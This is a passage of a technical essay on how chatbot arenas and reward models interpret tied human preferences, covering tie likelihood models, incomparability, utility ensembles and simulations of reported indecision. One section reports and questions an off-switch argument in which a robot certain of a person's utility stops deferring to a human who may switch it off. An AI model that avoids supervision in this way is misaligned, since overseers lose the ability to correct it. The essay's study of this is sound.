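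Public chatbot arenas make it hard to tell what a tie means. Each visitor types her own question, so usually nobody else votes on the same two replies, and she has little reason to vote on them again. The leaderboard combines votes on thousands of different questions. Arena ratings are based on chess ratings, in which a draw counts as evidence that the players are equally strong.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tests this assumption and finds that draws mostly do not show that two chatbots are equally able. The difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict a draw better than the gap between the chatbots' ratings does. Draws are still more common between evenly matched chatbots, as the earlier counts from Chatbot Arena showed. The paper suggests taking the question into account when updating ratings.

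The finding makes sense because a voter compares replies, not chatbots. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both say Paris, so the voter can be indifferent between the replies even though one chatbot is better. Two equally good chatbots can also answer a request for career advice so differently that almost every voter has a favourite.

The kind of question also affects which reading of a tie is plausible. Two correct answers to a factual question can be equally good, or a voter may be uncertain because they lack the knowledge to check them. In feedback on a job application, thoroughness and kindness can more easily conflict. A developer who counts every tie as half a win is therefore probably combining different kinds of judgment, and could sort the ties by type of question first. That would not settle what any single tie meant, but it would separate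 ties on arithmetic questions from ties on poems.

### Asking people which tie they mean

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that replacing the tie button with a separate button for each meaning of a tie would work. Wang considers offering one answer for equal options and another for options that are neither better, worse nor equal. Respondents would have to distinguish the second case reliably from uncertainty and indifference, which Wang thinks takes rigorous conceptual work that very few people could do. A small panel of experts might manage, but it would not represent the public whose values the developer wants to learn.

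The interviews suggest the public is more capable than this. With no labels to choose from, participants said that the pros and cons cancelled out, that they needed more information or that the decision would trouble them. Flanigan and Si also cite experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, where someone must decide whether to harm one person to save others. Many participants reported feeling conflicted as they made each judgment.

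But feeling conflicted about a choice does not mean the options are incomparable. The participant who expected to lose sleep had a reason for choosing one patient, so there was conflict without obvious incomparability. Options can also be incomparable without causing distress. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Neither may be better, and a small discount may not settle the matter, yet picking one arbitrarily seems appropriate. Raters would use a button marked "I feel torn" for high-stakes choices, but not for many of the ordinary cases where chatbot replies are incomparable.

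People may also have more than one reason for a tie. The participant whose points came out equal and the one who expected to lose sleep both also wanted more information. If they had to choose between separate buttons for each reason, they could report only part of what they thought.

Follow-up questions that need no philosophical vocabulary may work better. After a rater ties A and B, the developer could ask whether more information would help her decide, whether she would mind settling it with a coin toss, and whether correcting the mistake in A would change her answer. Wanting more information would suggest uncertainty, and minding the coin toss would count against indifference. The last question is a verbal version of the small-improvement test. The rater only has to describe her own case, and the analyst does the conceptual work that Wang doubts raters can do.

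This answers the objection about concepts but not the one about reliability. A rater may believe that knowing what employers want would let her choose, then receive the information and still be unable to choose. Her first answer would have suggested that the tie came from uncertainty, but her later one would suggest something else. Giving raters the information for a sample of pairs would show how often this happens.

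Follow-up questions also change how often people report ties. Flanigan and Si warn that people may overuse an indecision answer to avoid the effort of deciding. If a tie brings three more questions and a pick brings none, picking takes less effort. That would discourage careless ties, but it would also lead some raters who honestly see a tie to pick an option, and no follow-up question would reveal the tie.

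## What each reading implies for the learned utilities

A developer who has only the clicks, and cannot ask the rater anything else, still has to decide what to do with the ties before fitting a utility function. Suppose one rater compares replies A, A+ and B on different days, ten times per pair, and gives these answers:

| Pair | Picks | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 9 for A+, 1 for A | 0 |
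| A against B | 0 | 10 |
| A+ against B | 0 | 10 |

This is the small-improvement pattern with one stray vote for A. To fit utilities, the developer needs a *likelihood*, a formula that gives the probability of each answer for any utilities she might try. She then looks for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. The Bradley–Terry formula given earlier covers picks. It gives the probability σ(*d*) that the rater picks the first reply, where *d* is that reply's utility minus the other's. Ties need a separate formula, which is different for each reading of a tie.

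### Ties as equality

If a tie means indifference, the two options have equal utility. The rater's ties then imply that *u*(A) = *u*(B) and *u*(A+) = *u*(B), so *u*(A+) = *u*(A), and the model predicts that A+ and A will win equally often. In that case, A+ would win nine or more of ten comparisons with A only about 1% of the time. By this probabilistic version of the small-improvement argument, at least some of the ties were probably not indifference.

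Chatbot Arena and Christiano and colleagues apply the reading less strictly, by counting a tie as half a win for each reply. A tie then contributes ½ ln σ(*d*) + ½ ln σ(−*d*) to the logarithm of the likelihood. This is highest when *d* is zero and falls off slowly, so a tie pulls two utilities together without forcing them to be equal. For the rater above, the fit goes like this:

1. A+ has nine wins and ten ties, which makes 9 + 5 = 14 points from 20 comparisons. B has 10 points and A has 6.
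2. At the best fit, the points that the model predicts for each reply equal the points it actually has.
3. Only differences in utility matter, so we can set *u*(B) = 0. The record treats A+ and A as mirror images, so *u*(A+) = *x* and *u*(A) = −*x*.
4. The predicted points for A+ are 10σ(2*x*) from its comparisons with A and 10σ(*x*) from those with B. These must add up to 14.
5. Trying *x* = 0.5 gives 13.5 points and *x* = 0.6 gives 14.1. The answer is *x* ≈ 0.576.

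The utilities of A+, B and A are therefore about +0.58, 0 and −0.58. With these utilities, A+ should beat A 76% of the time, but it won 90%. A+ should also beat B 64% of the time, and B should beat A equally often. The rater stated neither of these last two preferences in 20 comparisons.

Pukdee and colleagues proved that when no Bradley–Terry model matches the data, such a fit finds the model closest to the observed preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it came up. (They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) Because of this weighting, if the developer had collected 100 comparisons of B with each of the other replies instead of ten, all of them ties, the same method would give *x* ≈ 0.13. The extra questions, which the rater can't answer, would lower the model's predicted chance of A+ beating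 A to only 57%, even though she was nearly certain about that pair.

A formula by Davidson from 1970 gives ties a probability of their own:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}.$$

The number ν sets how readily the rater reports ties. The ratio of picks for one reply to picks for the other is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. If this formula is right and ν = 1, so that equal replies tie half the time, counting ties as half-wins recovers exactly half of the true utility gap between two replies. Discarding the ties recovers the whole gap, because the tie term cancels from the ratio.

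### Ties as small differences

If the rater has a discrimination threshold δ and makes no mistakes, a tie shows only that the two utilities differ by no more than δ, so they need not be equal.

The nine wins out of ten imply that σ(*d*) = 0.9, where *d* is the gap between A+ and A, so *d* = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. B has to lie within δ of both replies, so δ must be at least half the gap, or 1.1. It must also be below 2.2, because A+ and A never tied. Any threshold in that range fits. With δ = 1.5, for example, B can lie anywhere within 0.4 of the midpoint.

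This calculation is a little too generous, because it allows for noise in the picks but not in the ties. In 1967, Rao and Kupper published a formula that allows for noise in both. The rater picks the first reply with probability σ(*d* − δ), picks the other with probability σ(−*d* − δ), and otherwise reports a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the formula came from the idea that some judges' "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences.

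With δ = 1.1 and B halfway between A and A+, this formula gives each comparison with B only a 40% chance of a tie, so the chance of twenty ties in a row is roughly one in 90 million. Ties become common only if the threshold is large compared with the noise, but then the stray vote for A over A+ becomes very unlikely. The best compromise is a threshold of about 3.7 and a gap of about 4.5 between A+ and A. With these values, the rater should tie on 81% of her comparisons with B and on 31% of those between A+ and A, although she never tied on the latter. She should pick A over A+ about once in 3,600 comparisons.

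So the threshold reading fits well only if that one vote was a slip of the finger. This is a modest assumption, since García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's indecision model also allows for slips.

Chen and colleagues tested the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Standard DPO, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula, requires a winner and a loser in every pair. When the researchers added nearly tied pairs to the training data and labelled the slightly better reply as the winner, the resulting models translated and summarised less well. When they replaced Bradley–Terry with either of the other two formulas, they could add the same pairs as ties without this decline.

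For the translation tasks, a model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and the tied pair was the two versions with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure. No human labeled any of the ties in these experiments. The results therefore show that formulas built for small differences work when the differences are small, but not how they would handle a tie between a blunt reply and a kind one.

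### Ties as ignorance

Suppose instead that the rater clicks "tie" whenever she doesn't know which reply is better, and that this happens with some probability *g* however far apart the replies are. She picks the first reply with probability (1 − *g*)σ(*d*), and a tie contributes ln *g* to the log-likelihood. Because *g* doesn't depend on the utilities, the developer would get the same best-fitting utilities by discarding the ties.

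Here that leaves ten votes, all between A+ and A. The estimated gap between their utilities is ln 9, or about 2.2, but the votes don't constrain B's utility, so +10 fits as well as −10. With only ten votes, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 60% to 98%, which puts the gap between about 0.4 and 4.

The ties do give information about the judge. If her rate of ignorance were the same for every pair, the best estimate of it would be 20 ties out of 30, or two in three. The chance of no ties in the ten comparisons of A+ with A would then be (1/3)¹⁰, or one in 59,000. Her ignorance must therefore depend on the pair. She can compare two versions of the same text, but she can't tell which is better when the texts differ in kind.

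Discarding ties is common. Chen and colleagues quote the Llama 3 developers, who trained on pairs with a better or significantly better reply and dropped pairs with similar ones. A reply that appears only in dropped pairs still gets a score, because a reward model is a neural network that scores any text it receives. That score depends on what the reply resembles in the rest of the training data, and it isn't marked as a guess.

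*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* gives some evidence for leaving draws out of rating updates. The researchers replayed votes from three public datasets of chatbot comparisons through four rating systems, and checked how well the current ratings predicted each new vote. When they stopped adjusting ratings after a draw, accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3% on average, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. For the Bradley–Terry system on votes about search assistants, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain came from dropping draws rather than from using fewer votes.

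These gains are small, and they concern ratings of whole chatbots, whereas a reward model scores individual replies. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found draws about 1.37 times as likely on questions with the lowest difficulty rating as on the others, which suggests that the replies were equally good rather than that the voters were ignorant. The developer would lose real information by discarding draws on such questions.

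The assumption that ignorance is unrelated to closeness is also doubtful, since people are more often unsure when two things are nearly equal. If ties come from a threshold, dropping them exaggerates the utility gaps. With a true gap of 1 and a threshold of ln 3 (about 1.1), which Chen and colleagues used so that equal replies would tie half the time, the Rao–Kupper formula gives 48% wins, 11% losses and 42% ties. Dropping the ties gives an estimated gap of 1.47, and counting them as half-wins gives 0.77. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias in measured preference strength caused by using the wrong model, and proposes a correction.

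### Ties as disagreement among several utilities

If A and B are incomparable or on a par, the tie implies that the rater has more than one utility function and that these functions disagree about the pair. It doesn't imply an equation or range for a single utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the likelihood of a tie between two options as one minus two terms. The first term equals 1 if every function favours the first option and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for the second option. A tie is therefore impossible if the functions agree and certain if they don't.

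For noisy raters, they replace each function's yes-or-no verdict with a probability. With two functions that favour the first reply with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the rater gives these answers:

$$P(\text{first}) = p_1 p_2, \qquad P(\text{second}) = (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \text{the rest}.$$

They use the bell curve for these probabilities. The logistic curve σ makes the figures comparable with the other fits.

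Suppose both functions put A+ ahead of A by the same amount, so that each ranks A+ higher with probability *p*. A pick for either option requires both functions to rank it higher, so with nine picks for A+ and one for A, A+ comes out higher in 18 of 20 rankings. The best estimate is therefore *p* = 0.9, and the gap is again ln 9 in each function. The model predicts 81% picks for A+, 1% for A and 18% ties. For B, one function must put it far above A+ and the other far below A. The exact distances hardly matter, because the probability of a tie is close to 1 once they are large.

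The earlier example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on thoroughness has this shape.

At their best fits, the two-utility model makes the 30 answers about 11,000 times as probable as the Rao–Kupper model does. This entire advantage comes from the single vote for A. If that vote was a mistake, both models can fit the other 29 answers arbitrarily closely, and the two-utility model has more free parameters.

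The formula also doesn't distinguish incomparability from parity, or either of them from the uncertainty of a rater who has one true set of weights but doesn't know what they are. Wang draws this last distinction by comparison with robust optimisation, a family of methods for planning under uncertainty that also uses a range of weights but assumes that one set is correct.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the rater choose among four answers, including separate ones for "equivalent" and "incomparable". Their formula scores each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. The score for picking an option rises with its total advantage across the rater's objectives, and the score for "incomparable" rises with how unevenly the advantages are spread. With a single objective and no "incomparable"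 answers, the formula becomes Davidson's, and also removing ties gives Bradley–Terry.

They also prove that the extra answer makes fitting harder. A Bradley–Terry fit with a linear utility has a bowl-shaped surface, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the best fit. With two or more objectives, no formula that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases keeps this shape. Suppose one function scores A higher and another scores B higher. Swapping the functions gives an equally good fit, but halfway between the two fits, both functions score the replies equally and the conflict disappears. The surface therefore has two valleys with a ridge between them, and a program can get stuck in the wrong place.

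### Comparisons that would separate a threshold from two utilities

The developer can decide between a threshold and two utilities by adding two replies. One is B+, the improved version of B from the earlier test, which we assume beats B nine times in ten. The other is A′, a version of A with a correction worth half as much as the one in A+, such as adding a missing comma. On the threshold reading, all the numbers lie on one scale, and δ is between 1.1 and 2.2.

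| New comparison | Fixed threshold | Two utilities that disagree widely about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| B+ against A | Picks B+ | Still ties |
| A′ against A | Ties | Picks A′ more often than not |

B lies about 1.1 above A and B+ lies 2.2 above B, so B+ leads A by about 3.3, which is more than any threshold in the range. Moving B within its allowed zone does not change this verdict. A′ leads A by only 1.1, a difference the rater can't detect or won't report. If she has two utilities and a correction improves the reply in both, only ordinary noise can hide the improvement. The formula gives A′ 56% of the answers and A 6%, with 38% ties.

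Repeated ties between B+ and A would rule out a fixed threshold. Choosing B+ over A would not rule out two utilities, because the improvement may have been larger than the disagreement. Comparing A′ with A helps in that case, since a long run of ties there is hard to explain without a threshold. As in the earlier tests, a threshold that varies by pair, or ignorance about some pairs, could produce the same answers as two utilities.

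### The case against a single utility

Almost no developer runs such tests. The standard method fits one number per reply to whatever answers are available, which assumes that the rater's preferences are complete. Suppose someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. She may have preferred Lisbon, found the cities impossible to rank and picked one arbitrarily, or started out undecided and deliberated until she had a preference. The record of her trip is the same in all three cases, so a system trained on such records can't reliably learn what she values, which Wang calls the *unreliability problem*.

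More data of the same kind doesn't help, because each record is ambiguous. For B, the half-win fit turns 20 refusals to rank into a 64% preference, and 2,000 refusals would only make that invented number more precise.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that the consequences go beyond bad estimates. They analyse a game in which a robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, which it infers from her choices. If she never makes mistakes, the robot can't lose by deferring to her. If she does make mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty about her utility, deferring is never its best move, because she can only add error.

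They then consider a careful person with two utilities who has to choose between incomparable options. They suppose that she weighs the two utilities in each case, and that the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. Her choices flip as a result, and an observer who assumes she has one utility interprets this as error. The apparent noise is largest where her two utilities conflict.

In the parity example, A scores 6 for thoroughness and 3 for kindness, A+ scores 6.5 and 3, and B scores 3 and 6. Suppose her weight on thoroughness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, A+ is then 0.25 better than both A and B. She picks A+ over A practically every time, because A+ is more thorough and equally kind. She picks A+ over B only when her weight on thoroughness is above 0.46, which happens about 65% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with one level of noise can't reproduce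 both rates, because the average advantage is the same in both comparisons.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that "the current AI-alignment procedure is flawed from the start", because annotators must always state a preference. That description is too sweeping, since many interfaces have a tie button. But the objection still applies if the developer later discards the ties or splits them evenly between the two responses.

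The step from apparent error to a robot that avoids supervision is weaker. It requires the robot to be certain about the human's utility, and Benavoli and colleagues recommend on separate grounds that robots represent their uncertainty. A robot that does so will sometimes defer even to a person who makes mistakes. Their result for several utilities is also more modest than the one it replaces. They prove that if the person is rational, no other action beats deferring on every utility, but acting at once may be unbeaten too, so deferring isn't necessarily the best action.

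Wang quotes Ruth Chang as saying that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices", and that such choices differ from uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy. If she is right, a set of utility functions would not be enough. It can flag a conflict, but Chang thinks a person resolves one by committing to an option, so she wants a human in the loop. Wang replies that Chang does not say which kind of AI she means, or why it should recognise hard choices when nobody demanded that of earlier software.

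Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a utility function can at best approximate people's preferences, since laboratory studies find those preferences to be incomplete. They suggest representing a person's values by several numbers per option, or by a range. They also sketch a model of human choice in which people judge options by separate standards, weigh the standards against each other where they can, and leave the comparison unresolved where they can't. They think learning a single reward suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to make the trade-offs, but a general assistant should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected agree on. Wang objects that such norms also produce hard choices. A good reviewer of job applications should be both thorough and kind, so replies A and B would be just as hard to rank.

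*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still mentions that utility models usually give each person a complete ordering of all outcomes, but its main objection is that an ordering doesn't record why one thing ranks above another. By that standard, even a perfect "incomparable" button would leave out most of what matters, since it would not show that thoroughness and kindness were the values in conflict.

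### Wang's ensemble

Wang proposes replacing the single reward model with several that weight the objectives slightly differently, much like the jury of rankings in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model. The system ranks one option above another only if every model scores it higher. If every model scores the two options the same, the system treats them as indifferent. If the models rank them differently, it treats the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option doesn't remove that disagreement, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test.

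For the job application, two models are enough, one with a weight of 0.4 on thoroughness and one with 0.6. Any weight in between gives a weighted average of their scores, so it produces the same ranking wherever theirs match. Both models rank A+ above A, but one ranks B above both versions and the other ranks it below both, which matches what the rater reported.

Wang explores the idea philosophically and does not test whether it is technically feasible. Finding the weights is difficult because somebody has to decide that 0.4 is acceptable and 0.35 is not, and Wang doubts that ordinary raters could supply reliable labels for hard choices. Disagreements between reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points would be a poor substitute, because they would mostly reflect gaps in the training data. The system would treat those gaps as conflicts between the rater's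 values.

The ensemble method also leaves open how to handle a hard choice once it is detected. Wang lists three possibilities: hand the choice to a human, pick at random, or build a system that can revise its own objectives until it has a preference. No known technology can revise its objectives the way people do, and Wang worries that a system that could might adopt goals that conflict with ours.

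### The case for a single utility

A chatbot asked for comments on a job application has to send a response, even if thoroughness and kindness can't be measured on a common scale. Wang concedes that automated systems often have to choose, since people build many of them to avoid making the choices themselves, and a car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

Choosing replies by a single utility often gives the rater one she could accept. The half-win fit ranks A+ first, and she picked another reply over A+ only once in 20 comparisons. She would object if the system sent A when A+ was available, and no single utility that fits her nine votes would make it do that. A complete ranking also protects against trading down, since a system that scores A+ above B and B above A will never swap A+ for B and then B for A.

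Drago and colleagues' formulas support this defence, although they wrote them to accommodate incomparability. They prove that comparisons identify the total of the rater's utilities across objectives, even when they can't fully identify the separate ones. If behaviour maximises the total, no alternative is better on every objective. In their formula, the ratio of picks for one reply to picks for the other depends only on this total. So if their model is right, a developer can discard every tie, fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the picks, and still recover the total.

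That result depends on the form assumed for the probabilities, and nobody has shown that raters behave that way. It also requires some comparisons in which the rater picks a winner, and the rater above never picked one in a comparison with B. Still, if the aim is a defensible compromise between objectives, one can accept incomparability and keep using the standard method.

Practical experience also supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the training method that uses reward models, calls the Bradley–Terry formula "a useful approximation of human preferences" that often works well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that reward functions are useful in practice because they are compact. A full list of a person's comparisons would take up a lot of space and give little guidance about a reply that nobody had rated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask that any replacement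 be compact too, which a large set of utility functions may not be.

But training uses the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and the approximation matters more there. A common objective rewards the chatbot for high-scoring replies and penalises it for drifting from its starting point, with the strength of the penalty set by a number β. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that the best solution multiplies the odds of producing one reply rather than another by *e* raised to the power of the utility gap divided by β. The half-win fit puts A+ ahead of B by 0.576. With β = 0.7, which they used in one of their translation experiments, the odds of producing A+ rather than B are multiplied by 2.3. With β = 0.1, which they used to sort summaries, the factor is more than 300.

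The rater would accept A+ on any single occasion, but training on her ties this way would make kind, brief replies almost disappear across a very large number of conversations, even though she never asked for that. Choosing one reply from three therefore requires much less of the utilities than deciding how often a chatbot should be blunt. A chatbot can also handle the hard cases without much trouble, because it has time to ask the user whether she wants a detailed critique or a gentle one, provided the developer kept some record of which choices were hard.

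## Simulations of learning from reported indecision

A record of hard choices might also help a developer learn what a rater values. This is difficult to check with real raters because nobody knows the true weights they give their priorities. In a simulation, a researcher can choose the weights, have an artificial rater answer questions, and measure how closely a learning program recovers the weights. Flanigan and Si ran such simulations in July 2026, using their model of a person with several priorities.

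### Adding up the evidence

In the model, each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For every priority, the rater multiplies the weight by the difference between the two options and credits the result to the option that the priority favours. If the two sides' totals are *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, then

$$r = s_1 + s_2, \qquad \kappa = s_1 - s_2.$$

The rater is indifferent if *r* is below a threshold τ<sub>r</sub>, because little is at stake. If *r* is at least τ<sub>r</sub>, she is conflicted when |κ| is less than a fraction τ<sub>κ</sub> of *r*, and otherwise prefers the option with more evidence.

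Suppose thoroughness and kindness each have a weight of 0.5, and both thresholds are 0.4. Reply A scores 0.9 for thoroughness and 0.3 for kindness, and reply B scores 0.2 and 0.8. After weighting, A's lead of 0.7 in thoroughness is worth 0.35, and B's lead of 0.5 in kindness is worth 0.25. The table also includes A+, which scores 1.0 and 0.3, and a poor reply C, which scores 0.1 and 0.4.

| Pair | Evidence for each | *r* | κ | 0.4 × *r* | State |
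|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.35 and 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Conflict |
| A+ and A | 0.05 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Indifference |
| A and C | 0.40 and 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.18 | Prefers A |

"Indifference" here works like a discrimination threshold and does not mean exact equality, since A+ is more thorough than A and just as kind. A rater who reliably prefers A+ to A, like the one in the previous section, would need a τ<sub>r</sub> no higher than 0.05.

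Conflict, by contrast, is close to a disagreement among several utilities. A rater is conflicted exactly when changing each weight by up to a fraction τ<sub>κ</sub> of its size could reverse the ranking. With equal weights and a τ<sub>κ</sub> of 0.2, each weight can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the same range as in the earlier multi-utility example. A rater can also remain conflicted after a small improvement to one option. If A+ replaces A in the comparison with B, κ rises to 0.15, but 0.4 × *r* is 0.26, so the rater is still conflicted.

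Flanigan and Si add noise to the answers. Their formula for picks and conflict is the Rao–Kupper formula with a threshold proportional to *r*. At the noise level in their simulations, the rater reports a conflict between A and B 77% of the time, picks A 20% of the time and B 3%.

### When undecided people have to pick

The simulated task is to choose one of five candidates, such as patients waiting for a kidney. Each candidate has a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five features, and each priority concerns one feature. Flanigan and Si drew 40 random sets of true weights, using a method that usually let one or two priorities dominate.

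The learning program is given the features but not the weights, so it keeps a collection of plausible sets of weights. In each round it evaluates 50 random pairs of candidates and selects the pair whose answer should give the most information about the weights. It then uses the answer to update the collection.

To test forced choice, Flanigan and Si set both thresholds to 0.25 and had the program assume a Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated people were undecided, they picked in one of several ways. If they answered just as Bradley–Terry predicts, the program recovered the weights almost perfectly. The other three ways of picking gave weight errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error, but the resulting choices were usually good:

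| How an undecided person picks | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority on which the candidates differ | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the share of the usual gap between the best and worst candidates that is lost by choosing with the learned weights. The worst-case loss is the loss on the least favourable possible set of candidates.

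A two-priority example shows how these can differ so much. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for thoroughness and 0.4 for kindness, but the program learns 0.7 and 0.3. Both sets of weights rank most pairs the same way. But if one reply is 1 point kinder and 0.45 points less thorough than another, it is better by 0.13 under the true weights and worse by 0.015 under the learned ones. Large mistakes require options with strong and opposite advantages, and random candidates seldom differ that way.

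The errors also differed in direction. People who followed their most important priority made it look even more important, by 0.13 on average and in 38 of 40 runs. People who favoured candidates like themselves pushed the learned weights towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs. Coin tosses caused errors in no consistent direction.

Removing the tie button may therefore do little harm if a developer only wants to select good replies and can tolerate rare bad choices. It would more often mislead a developer who reads the learned weights as a description of what the rater values.

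Nobody knows which of these habits best describes real people. Benavoli and colleagues show that a standard model of noisy choice can describe someone forced to choose between options she cannot tell apart, which is close to the harmless case. But most people who would have flipped a coin to decide who got a kidney apparently leaned towards the same patient when they had to choose, so coin tossing does not describe them well.

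### When people can report indecision

In another set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let the artificial people say they were undecided, and compared programs that used those answers with one that discarded them. They also included a forced-choice program under ideal conditions, with every answer following the Bradley–Terry model. Each program could ask 100 questions. These are the results with both thresholds at 0.4, where the largest possible weight error is 2:

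| Treatment of indecision | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| People report it and the program uses it | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| People must pick, under ideal conditions | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| People report it and the program discards it | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The program that used undecided answers needed about 25 questions to bring the weight error below 0.05, few enough that a real person might be willing to answer them. It did nearly as well when it had to learn the thresholds along with the weights. Forced choice did better only at the highest thresholds, where people are undecided on almost every comparison but the ideal forced answers still provide information.

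The comparison of A and B shows how a tie can be informative. The two replies are equally good overall when thoroughness has a weight of about 0.42. If the rater has to choose and picks A, that choice shows only that the weight is probably higher. If the rater instead reports a conflict, neither side has more than about 2.3 times as much evidence as the other, so the weight is probably between 0.23 and 0.63.

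Part of the gain comes from the generous assumption that the simulated people never make mistakes about indifference, though they sometimes confuse conflict with a preference. If two options differ only in thoroughness, by 0.8, then *r* is 0.8 times the weight on thoroughness. With a threshold of 0.4, "indifferent" means the weight is below 0.5, and any other answer means it is at least 0.5. Questions like this let a program narrow down the weight quickly. Flanigan and Si also tested a program that did not know the form of the noise, and it learned just as fast, but it still assumed error-free reports of indifference. Real raters would presumably make mistakes about indifference too, and the advantage would be smaller.

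### Why dropping undecided answers biases the estimate

Discarding undecided answers wastes questions, because those questions still count towards the 100. The program also doesn't learn that a type of pair leaves the person undecided, so it keeps asking about similar pairs. As the thresholds rose, undecided answers came to dominate.

Asking more questions would not necessarily fix the error, because dropping conflicts exaggerates the gaps between options, just as dropping ties does with a fixed threshold. In the example above, A wins 86% of the picks that remain after the conflicts are dropped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would win only 73% if the two priorities had equal weights, so the program has to raise the weight on thoroughness from 0.5 to about 0.57 to fit the 86%. The size of this distortion varies from pair to pair, so no single correction removes it. Discarding reports of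 indifference causes a different problem, because it removes the pairs with small differences, which may be needed to work out some of the weights.

With thresholds of 0.6, the weight error after 100 questions was 0.62 for the program that discarded undecided answers and 0.012 for the one that used them.

Dropping ties exaggerates the margins in real votes too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recalculated the margins between chatbots in Chatbot Arena votes under different treatments of ties. Counting ties as half-votes reduced the smaller margins, and the paper concludes that dropping ties makes two chatbots look easier to tell apart than they are. Because ties are most common between evenly matched chatbots, dropping them also removes the most evidence from the closest contests.

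Dropping ties does less harm when they are true equalities. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to repair programs that predict what will happen next in simple games. Its artificial judge calls a tie only when two predictions have exactly the same error. Counting these ties as half a win for each side made little difference compared with dropping them, and neither approach was consistently better. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, counting ties reduced the final error from 0.115 to 0.086 for a simple method but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 for RENEW, and the margins of error overlapped.

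### One button for indecision or two

Flanigan and Si tested whether it helps to report indifference and conflict separately. One program received a separate answer for each state, and another received a single "undecided" answer for either. The two programs learned at almost the same speed.

The program can usually work out whether an undecided person is indifferent or conflicted. Because the weights add up to 1, *r* is a weighted average of the differences between the two options. A and B differ by 0.7 in thoroughness and 0.5 in kindness, so *r* is between 0.5 and 0.7 whatever the weights are. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so an undecided answer about A and B must mean conflict. A and A+ differ by at most 0.1, so an undecided answer about them must mean indifference. Pairs with both large and small differences are harder to classify, but the program soon learns roughly which priorities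 matter and can then make a good guess.

This depends on knowing the features and how the person becomes undecided. A developer who sees only the text of two replies knows neither. The result also concerns only how fast a program learns the weights. Flanigan and Si think distinguishing indifference from conflict is useful for other reasons, since indifference shows where a person would be flexible in a compromise and conflict shows where the decision is morally difficult. Reports of conflict would also help a developer identify when a chatbot should ask the user what she wants.

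### How far the results carry over

The simulated people report their states honestly, apart from noise, whereas real raters may overuse or avoid a tie button to save effort. The simulated people also answer according to the same model the program uses to interpret their answers, so the results do not test that model.

The simulated people are also very indecisive. The scores of two random candidates differ by one-third on average, so with a threshold of 0.4, *r* is too low for a preference in about two-thirds of random pairs. Conflict adds more undecided answers. By comparison, real people chose the coin in 30% of answers about kidney patients. The benefit may be smaller than the figures above for raters who seldom tie.

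Letting the program choose the questions probably helps too. The successful programs mixed questions that drew picks with questions that drew undecided answers. Flanigan and Si note that random questions might produce fewer informative ties. On a public chatbot site, visitors write the questions, so a program has much less control over the comparisons.

In an earlier study, *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) examined how a robot should choose its questions, using both simulated and real people. They note that a robot that tries to halve the remaining possibilities may ask whether someone prefers it to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Few people could answer that. Their robot instead estimates how much it will learn from a question after allowing for the person's own uncertainty, the same measure that Flanigan and Si's program uses.

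In some simulations, people could also answer "about equal", with a probability given by the Rao–Kupper formula. At the threshold Bıyık and colleagues chose, the simulated people would give that answer 46% of the time when the options were identical. Allowing it reduced the number of wrong answers in all four simulated tasks, which may partly explain why the robots learned faster. The real participants, 15 for the simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot, had to pick one of the options. They found the new questions easier than the old kind. The study's evidence for an "about equal" button therefore comes only from simulations, although its evidence for choosing better questions includes results from real people.

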